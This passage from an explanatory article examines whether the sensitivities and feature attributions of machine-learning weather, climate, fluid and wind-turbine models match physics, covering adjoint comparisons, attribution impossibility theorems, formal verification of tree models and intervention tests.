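Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) reached a less favourable result in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*. *Data assimilation* adjusts a forecast's initial state to fit new observations, and a common method uses sensitivities to decide what to adjust. The paper compared sensitivities from two AI models with those from the adjoint of MPAS-A, a global simulator, for a six-hour forecast from 1 January 2022. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is entirely a neural network. NeuralGCM solves equations for large-scale air motion and uses neural networks for smaller processes.

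The chosen output was the temperature at one point in the core of a jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere. The table shows which conditions six hours earlier affected that temperature.

| Earlier condition | MPAS-A | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A wave pattern upstream | Only the same point |
| West–east wind | A smooth pattern upstream | A similar but noisier pattern, plus a strong spot at the same point |
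| Humidity | A pattern upstream | A pattern about ten times stronger, plus a strong spot at the same point |

In a wind of 50 m/s, air travels 1,080 kilometres in six hours, so the temperature at a point should depend mostly on conditions far upstream. In a forward test, however, a small change to the wind at that point still had a strong effect there six hours later in GraphCast, but none in MPAS-A.

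Tian and colleagues checked GraphCast's forward and backward calculations against each other, and the results matched to 15 digits, so these patterns do not come from a mistake in calculating the derivatives.

As in the stable regions of the Lorenz system, such a fault may barely affect the forecast. In the towns example, a model that predicts no change at C has a sensitivity of 1 to C and none to A or B. Its error is only 0.16°C if the towns start at 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2°C, but 4°C if cold air has just reached A and the temperatures are 4, 10 and 10.2°C.

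The tenfold difference in humidity is weaker evidence against GraphCast. The MPAS-A adjoint leaves out convection and other processes too small for its grid, while GraphCast's sensitivities include their effects. Extra moisture can condense and heat the air, so an adjoint without these processes probably understates the effect of humidity. Moisture was the main influence in the COAMPS adjoint, which included clouds and rain. The missing upstream pattern in temperature is stronger evidence against GraphCast, because MPAS-A directly represents the movement of air by large-scale wind.

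NeuralGCM's sensitivities did have a realistic upstream pattern, as expected from its conventional equations for air motion. But they were noisy at various heights, particularly for temperature. Tian and colleagues think the noise comes from the networks that handle smaller-scale processes. In the title of a 2026 paper on the same subject, they describe "fundamental limitations" in the sensitivities of machine-learning weather models.

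GraphCast looks better in other comparisons. Doyle and Lloveras show its sensitivities for a 48-hour rainfall forecast beside those of COAMPS as an example of agreement. The choice of output may explain part of the difference. The sensitivity of a regional average is the average of the sensitivities for each point in the region, so noise that differs from point to point partly cancels. A data assimilation system that corrects the forecast at individual points would not benefit from this cancellation.

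### A reference with the same equations

When a network and a simulator differ in grid, variables and physical processes, any of these differences could explain a disagreement between them. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) removed these differences by studying a simpler system in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*. They define *sensitivity fidelity* as a second test alongside prediction error, which requires a model's responses to small changes in its inputs to match a trusted reference or, where none exists, established physical knowledge.

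Chen and colleagues simulated two-dimensional convection in a fluid between a warm lower plate and a cold upper one. The Lorenz system is a drastic simplification of the same process. The state consists of temperature and two velocity components on a grid of 128 by 64 points, or 24,576 numbers. They trained four types of network on 50 of the simulations and tested them on 20 others. They used an adjoint of the same simulation to compute the reference sensitivities. The chosen output was the average temperature in a small region 20 forecast steps ahead.

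They used two measures of agreement. *Cosine similarity* is like a correlation but without subtracting the averages. *Relative error* is the same calculation as the normalised RMSE described earlier. The towns example gives these values:

| Model | Sensitivity to A, B and C | Cosine similarity | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 0.64, 0.32, 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| Too spread out | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
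| Twice as strong | 1.28, 0.64, 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| No sensitivity | 0, 0, 0 | Undefined | 1 |
| C stays the same | 0, 0, 1 | 0.06 | 1.67 |

The four networks had these approximate average results:

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Cosine similarity | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | 2 |

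All four models forecast well, and their average errors stayed below about 12% of the size of the true state even after 100 steps. But the sensitivities of three models had a relative error above 1, meaning they were further from the adjoint's sensitivities than a map of zeros would have been.

The Swin Transformer is the clearest example of a model with accurate forecasts but poor sensitivities. Over the 20 steps used for the sensitivity test, its forecasts were nearly as accurate as IFactFormer-RB's. In the example Chen and colleagues plot, the adjoint's temperature sensitivities form a continuous band along the edge of a rising or sinking current that later enters the target region. The Swin Transformer's sensitivities break into patches of mixed sign, with exaggerated values near the target.

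The most accurate network also had the best sensitivities, so accuracy and fidelity do not have to conflict. Four networks are too few to estimate how strongly the two are usually correlated. The experiment also does not show which design features produce good sensitivities. Chen and colleagues suggest some explanations but say that testing them would require controlled experiments. Starting weights could also affect the sensitivities, as they did for the small networks on turbine A.

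Chen and colleagues also made larger changes to the initial state and ran them through the simulation and each network. Each network's sensitivities predicted its own response well, so they described the network correctly. But the networks' responses differed from the simulation's, and the Swin Transformer's differed most. This matters for *ensemble forecasts*, in which forecasters run a model from many slightly different initial states to estimate uncertainty. A network that responds wrongly to small differences can give a misleading range of possibilities even if its single forecast is good.

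### Sensitivities without a physical reference

For many forecasts, researchers have no suitable adjoint. Chen and colleagues studied one such case, CTEFNet, a network that predicts El Niño from 12 months of ocean and atmosphere maps. They applied three tests to its sensitivities:

- **Consistency.** The main patterns appeared across 11 El Niño events and remained after leaving out any one of the three most extreme.
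- **Response to actual changes.** The sensitivities correctly predicted how the network's forecast changed when the researchers altered its inputs.
- **Known physics.** The patterns matched established precursors of El Niño. For example, warm water in the eastern Pacific weakens the trade winds, which lets more warm water move east.

Only the last of these checks tests the physics. In the convection experiment, the Swin Transformer's sensitivities also predicted the model's own responses, even though the sensitivities were badly wrong. A spurious pattern learned from the training data could likewise appear in every event. Chen and colleagues describe their El Niño result as consistent with known dynamics, not as direct validation.

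Laloyaux and colleagues relied even more on expert judgement in their study of GraphDOP, a network from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GraphDOP learns directly from satellite and weather-station measurements. In one test, they examined a 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean. Early in training, the forecast was barely sensitive to readings from a satellite channel that responds to air temperature. By the end, it depended most on readings west of the island, where the prevailing wind comes from.

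Laloyaux and colleagues also examined forecasts of surface pressure in Ireland as the remains of Hurricane Martin approached in November 2022. The most important humidity readings were slightly west of Ireland for the 24-hour forecast, and further west for the 48-hour and 72-hour forecasts. They interpret this as a sign that GraphDOP uses water vapour to follow the storms, but concede that their comparison with a physical model's methods is "arguably speculations".

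Checking that a sensitivity is in the right place is a weak test, because it could still have the wrong sign or be ten times too strong, and a meteorologist looking at the map might not notice. Experts are better at catching impossible patterns, such as influence from places too far away to matter. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) cites Rasp and Thuerey's finding that a network's temperature forecast depended on too large an area. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that experts can disagree about what is reasonable, and that an explanation can match a scientist's expectations without reflecting how the model works.

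Researchers could probably test GraphDOP more strictly by comparing it with ECMWF's physical forecasting system. That system has an adjoint, a type of tool that weather centres already use to measure how sensitive a forecast is to individual observations. Researchers could calculate these sensitivities in both systems for the same storm and satellite readings. The two systems use observations differently, so the comparison would not be exact, but it could reveal wrong signs and large differences in strength.

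### Whether similar maps count as agreement

The formula for wind power is simple enough that a person can work out by hand that denser air should raise output. Nobody can check a map of a million sensitivities from a weather simulator by hand, so disagreements between the simulator and the AI model are harder to resolve. A simulator may also be less independent of the model it checks than the wind study's baseline was. ERA5 combines observations with forecasts from a physical model, so a network trained on ERA5 could share approximations with the simulator used to check the network.

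Comparing maps by eye can make two models seem to agree more than they do. Baño-Medina and colleagues used different colour scales for different maps, which makes patterns easier to see but differences in strength harder to judge. SFNO's peak sensitivities were generally lower than COAMPS's, but the totals across the map were similar. The researchers attribute this to small influences from irrelevant inputs, which are easy to overlook when the colours draw attention to the peaks.

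Point-by-point measures can have the opposite problem. Suppose the reference sensitivities across a narrow moisture filament are −1, 2, −1 and 0 at four neighbouring grid points. If the network has the same pattern one point further along, its values are 0, −1, 2 and −1. The two maps show the same filament, but their correlation is −0.67. A displacement of one grid point might not matter for a storm forecast, but a filament with the wrong sign would.

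Similar maps are useful evidence if researchers decide beforehand which features should match, such as the filament's position and sign. Researchers can also shift one map until the correlation is highest, then report that correlation, the distance shifted and the difference in strength separately.

These figures would still need a baseline, and neither the Xynthia study nor the GraphCast study reports how closely the adjoints of two physical simulators agree on the same event. If COAMPS and another simulator had a correlation of 0.75 for a storm, a network with a correlation of 0.7 would be doing almost as well as a physical model, but if the simulators had a correlation of 0.95, the network's lower correlation would need explaining.

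## What a high score does not prove

A close match between a model's attributions and the baseline model's does not prove that the model has learned the physics. Correlation can miss effects of the wrong size, and the agreement score leaves most of the variation in test error unexplained. Even if the two models' attributions matched exactly on every record, that would not be enough to show that the model had learned the physics.

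### Conditions outside the records

The Shapley values for one record depend on the model's output for eight inputs, each with wind speed at either its measured value or its reference value. If no record has a wind speed above 20 m/s, the calculation never runs the model above that speed.

Take the simplified 2,000 kW turbine again, but let it shut down above 25 m/s, as real turbines do. A data-driven model matches it exactly up to 20 m/s, then predicts 2,000 kW at every higher speed. With density and turbulence at their reference values and a reference wind speed of 4 m/s, the two compare as follows:

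| Wind speed (m/s) | Baseline output (kW) | Model output (kW) | Wind-speed attribution in both (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 593 | 593 | 519 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,926 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,926 |
| 26 (not in the records) | 0 | 2,000 | Not calculated |

On any set of records with wind speeds up to 20 m/s, the two models have identical attributions for every feature and a perfect agreement score. At 26 m/s, their predictions differ by the turbine's full output. The wind study's data could produce a model that fails to predict storm shutdowns, because Letzgus and Müller removed periods without production, which left few or no shutdowns to learn from.

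The gap can also lie inside the range of every feature. Suppose that air denser than 1.25 kg/m³ occurred only with winds below 8 m/s. The eight inputs combine each record's values only with the reference values, so the calculation never pairs dense air with strong wind. A model that predicts 500 kW too much for that pairing gets the same attributions as a model that predicts it correctly.

More features create more of these gaps. *HydroTuring* calculates that, for river models, dividing six variables into ten ranges each makes a million combinations, of which 40 years of daily records can cover at most 1.5%. Three features divided the same way make only 1,000 combinations. In principle, 5,000 validation records could cover them all, but most weather falls into a few of them.

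*Response curves* cover this gap. The modeller holds density and turbulence fixed, raises the wind speed in small steps and plots the output of both models. Going from 0 to 30 m/s in steps of 0.1, at ten densities and ten levels of turbulence, takes 30,100 outputs per model, compared with up to 40,000 for the Shapley values of 5,000 records. The curves show where the models diverge, but where there is no data, the modeller needs other knowledge, such as the manufacturer's shutdown speed, to decide which model is right.

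### What a single attribution can reveal

Even for conditions in the records, a feature's attribution does not show what would happen if the feature changed slightly. In the simplified turbine, wind speed has an attribution of 1,926 kW at 14 m/s, but a wind 1 m/s faster would produce no more power.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. They consider someone who sees a feature's attribution at one data point and has to decide how the model responds to small changes in that feature, for example whether its output rises or falls. The theorem has three conditions:

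- The attribution method is complete and linear. *Linear* means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.
- The feature's reference value lies outside the small range of values in question. If the method averages over many reference points, some of them must lie outside it.
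- The model could be any member of a flexible class. Whatever the response near the data point, the class must include models that combine it with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks usually meet this condition.

Let p be the lowest probability with which a decision rule recognises a falling model, over all falling models in the class, and let q be the same for rising models. The theorem states that

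p + q ≤ 1

A rule that recognises every falling model at least 80% of the time must therefore be right about some rising model no more than 20% of the time. Someone who ignored the attribution and answered "falling" 80% of the time would do just as well.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the data point, then bends them further away until their attributions are equal. Here is a version with wind speed as the only feature, where the attribution is simply the output minus the output at the reference point:

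| Wind speed (m/s) | Rising model: output (kW) | Rising model: attribution (kW) | Falling model: output (kW) | Falling model: attribution (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (reference) | 74 | 0 | 74 | 0 |
| 9.9 | 1,123 | 1,049 | 1,192 | 1,118 |
| 10 | 1,157 | 1,083 | 1,157 | 1,083 |
| 10.1 | 1,192 | 1,118 | 1,123 | 1,049 |

Both models have an attribution of 1,083 kW at 10 m/s, but their attributions at 9.9 and 10.1 m/s are enough to tell them apart.

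The theorem therefore does not carry over directly to a check that pools thousands of records. Under completeness, each record's attributions sum to the difference between the model's prediction and its output at the reference point. Two models with the same reference output and the same attributions on every record must then make the same predictions on those records. If the records lie close together and both models are smooth, the models can't behave very differently between records either.

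But the agreement score leaves out much of this evidence. Suppose a model has the correct power curve except that its output drops as wind speed rises from 9.9 to 10.1 m/s, as in the table. On ten records from 5 to 12 m/s, including the three in the table, its wind-speed attributions still have a correlation of 1.00 with the correct ones, to two decimal places. A modeller would have to look at the profile itself to see the fault.

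The large neural network in the wind study probably meets the condition about flexible models. Piecewise linear regression does not, because it can bend only at the fixed boundaries between its six segments.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended strongly on the feature near a given example. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost all experiments. Each guess used a single attribution, so these results do not measure how much one could learn from a whole profile.

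*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a related result for decision trees. It calls an explanation informative if the explanation reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have made a given prediction. The Shapley values for one data point are informative if the tree is known to be shallow, but not if it can have any depth. The paper also shows that an explanation can become informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the data point. Pooling nearby records provides some of the same information, though without a guarantee.

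Pooling gets harder as the number of features grows. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors who don't trust a model's provider and check many of its predictions and explanations for consistency. When the model has many features, the number of predictions and explanations they need can be unreasonably large. This is a minor concern for a turbine model with three features, but the weather model SFNO has about 76 million inputs.

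A modeller can find out how a model responds to a small change by making the change and running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs will give the right answer if there is a limit to how steeply the output can change. In one of their examples, the task is to tell whether a 5% change in ten pixels containing a watermark can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such a dependence over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a wind model, a response curve shows how the output responds with far less computation.

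### Rules that must hold everywhere

Response curves still sample a finite number of inputs. For some models, a computer can check a physical rule for every possible input within a chosen range. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Krishna Kumar did this for the models of sideways ground movement described earlier. The data came from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake and had four features: groundwater depth, slope, strength of shaking, and distance to the nearest free face, such as a riverbank. Kumar set four rules:

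| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A | Predict no spreading if groundwater is more than 5 m deep |
| B | Never lower the predicted risk when shaking gets stronger |
| C | Predict no spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face if shaking is below 0.35 g |
| D | Predict no spreading under the conditions of rule C if the slope is also below 0.1% |

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. Rule D is a weaker version of rule C, so any model that satisfies C also satisfies D.

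The method works because a tree-based model gives the same output throughout each of a finite number of regions. Kumar illustrates it with two small trees whose outputs add up, where a positive total means that the model predicts spreading. For groundwater deeper than 5 m, the possible totals are these:

| Shaking | Within 1 km of a free face | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 g | 0.10 | −0.40 |
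| 0.42 g or more | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Two totals are positive, so the model breaks rule A. One of Kumar's real models has 100 trees with 2,380 end points, so listing every combination would take too long. Kumar instead used a solver, a program that uses logic either to find an input that breaks the rule or to prove that none exists.

These are the results for the five models that Kumar verified fully:

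| Model | Rules satisfied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | None | 82.5% |
| Boosted trees, constrained on three features | B | 69.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine, unconstrained | None | 80.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine, constrained on shaking | B | 70.5% |
| Explainable boosting machine, constrained on all four features | B, C, D | 67.2% |

An *explainable boosting machine* adds one curve per feature and a few interactions between pairs of features. The constraints fix the direction of a feature's effect. For example, they can make risk fall as groundwater gets deeper. They cannot guarantee rule A, because risk can fall with depth and still be too high at 5 m.

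Shapley values would not have exposed one of the clearest violations. At a site with groundwater 5.65 m deep, the unconstrained boosted trees gave a 91% probability of spreading. The attributions, in log-odds, were +1.67 for distance, +0.61 for shaking and +0.52 for slope. Groundwater came last at −0.12, which has the correct sign. An engineer would see a steep site with strong shaking near a free face and probably find the prediction reasonable. The attributions correctly describe how the model reached its output, but they don't show that the output exceeds the limit set by rule A.

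Testing many inputs can miss violations too. Kumar ran the same model on an even grid of 1.6 billion inputs and found no violation of rule C, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations occurred within a 5-metre range of distances from the free face, and the grid sampled that distance only about every 17 metres. This violation matters less than the one at 91%, because the model put the probability at only 54% and the range is so narrow. When a solver reports a violation, the user therefore still needs to check how large and how common the violations are.

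The earlier comparison of 33 variants, in which constrained models were less accurate, covers only rule B. Kumar measured compliance with that rule on 120 sampled profiles per model and did not prove it for each variant. The comparison also does not show that obeying physics makes predictions worse in general, because the training and test sites were all from the same earthquake. The unconstrained models could gain accuracy from patterns peculiar to Christchurch, and a second earthquake might reverse the ranking. The thresholds in rules A and C are also local engineering judgments, not laws of physics, though the unconstrained boosted trees broke rule A at every threshold Kumar tried from 3 to 6 m.

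For wind turbines, a solver could check whether a random forest ever predicts less power when only air density rises. Kumar's shortcut for this kind of rule is to check each tree separately, because if every tree satisfies the rule, so does their sum or average. A forest can still satisfy the rule when some trees break it, as long as the other trees offset them. Since forests fit some noise, a useful rule would probably allow small drops in predicted power, say 10 kW. Verifying neural networks is possible but takes more computation.

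### Altering the input

A modeller can also change part of a real input and see whether the prediction responds as physics requires. The result is easy to misread if the comparison is unfair. *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?* (Chakraborty and Chen, October 2026) shows this in a study of four neural operators that predict the airflow around an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing. Each operator received 20 measured snapshots of the velocity and predicted the next 20.

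They took the 10% of grid cells with the most energetic velocity fluctuations and replaced the velocity there with its average over the 20 snapshots, which removed the fluctuations but kept the mean flow. For comparison, they did the same to a random 10% of the cells. The table shows how much more the predicted fluctuation energy changed in the first case than in the second, as a fraction of the original prediction. It also shows each network's ordinary forecast errors, relative to the measured values.

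| Network | Extra response to energetic cells | Velocity error | Fluctuation-energy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 0.35 | 0.121 | 0.533 |
| FNO | 0.42 | 0.083 | 0.540 |
| CNO | 0.40 | 0.102 | 0.653 |
| Transolver | 0.49 | 0.156 | 0.840 |

The extra response was positive in all 23 experimental runs for every network, but this does not show that the networks had learned which parts of the flow matter, because the two changes were not equally large. If the energetic cells contain half of all the fluctuation energy and a random 10% of cells contains a tenth of it, a network that weighted all the energy equally, wherever it was, would still respond about five times as strongly to the change in the energetic cells. Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge this and treat the result as a measure of how strongly the networks respond, not as evidence of physical importance. Transolver, the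 network with the largest extra response, also had the worst forecasts by both measures.

A fairer test would remove equal amounts of energy, for example by weakening the fluctuations in the energetic cells rather than removing them. Even that would show only where the network responds most, not whether its response is correct. No one has measured or simulated the flows in the altered snapshots, so there is no true outcome to compare with the prediction. Running a trusted simulator from a physically possible altered flow would provide one.

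A lower forecast error also does not prove that a model predicts the right total energy, so a modeller who needs that total to be right has to check it directly. CNO predicted velocity more accurately than the comparison model but fluctuation energy less accurately, a pattern that appeared in 18 of the 23 runs. In another test, Chakraborty and Chen artificially shrank the comparison model's fluctuations by 2.5% in one direction and 6.5% in the other. The velocity and fluctuation-energy errors both fell slightly, even though the predicted fluctuation energy dropped from about 82% of the measured value to 76%. When they chose the amount of shrinkage on some runs and tested it on others, the model still lost energy, but the improvement in the fluctuation-energy error was no longer clear.

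### Interventions with a known answer

Controlled interventions are more useful when the correct response is known from physics. For wind turbines, the density correction provides that response. In the earlier example, a 10 m/s wind at 1.1 kg/m³ was equivalent to a 9.71 m/s wind at 1.2 kg/m³. A modeller can give both inputs to a trained model, with turbulence unchanged, and check how closely the outputs match. This tests both the size and the sign of the density effect without requiring measured power.

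*HydroTuring* uses paired runs in 18 of its 37 tests. In one pair, both runs have the same rain but one has warmer air, which should reduce runoff. A model that ignores temperature can still balance its water budget perfectly, so checking single runs cannot reveal the problem.

A physical rule can test a model only in cases where the rule applies. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a test only if the altered case still meets the rule's assumptions and the allowed error is larger than the numerical error of the measurement. One of the paper's networks predicts flow past a cylinder with a median error of about 2% over one step, yet it violated mirror symmetry by roughly an order of magnitude. Li and colleagues treat this as a stress test, not proof of a fault, because the symmetry was only approximate in their setup.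 For a second problem, they rejected a rule that assumes constant density because the air was compressible. Similarly, a rule that 5% denser air gives 5% more power is valid on the rising part of a turbine's power curve, but applying it at rated power would wrongly fail a good model.

The test itself can be checked on models with known faults. Before adding a test, *HydroTuring* tries it on models that obey the physics exactly (18 in all) and on deliberately broken ones (59 in all). A useful test passes the first group and fails the second. One broken model loses 15% of its water, yet it scores 0.93 for accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.97 for a similar model that conserves water. A wind modeller could check the agreement score the same way, using copies of the baseline model with a density effect that is reversed, too large or independent of density. If these copies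 pass a proposed cut-off, the cut-off is too lenient or the score is the wrong measure.

### Later years and other sites

All of these checks compare a model with physical rules that are already written down, so they cannot reveal an effect missing from both. Physics-based models also fail some tests. In *HydroTuring*, conventional river models based on physical processes passed 76% of the tests that applied to them, only slightly more than the 74% for AI-based models.

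Only new measurements can show whether a model works in conditions that its developers did not anticipate. They are most informative when they come from a different year or place rather than from neighbouring records. The airfoil results looked almost the same on a second set of data, where the comparison model's extra response was 0.346 instead of 0.351, but both sets came from the same 23 runs. Letzgus and Müller studied four turbines at one site and suggest testing their findings on more data and over longer periods.

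A modeller with data from several wind farms can train on all but one and measure the errors of both the data-driven model and the baseline model on the remaining farm. If both models do much worse there, the likely causes are an effect that neither includes, such as wakes from nearby turbines, or a difference in the instruments. If only the data-driven model does much worse, it has probably learned something specific to the training farms, even if its agreement score is high.
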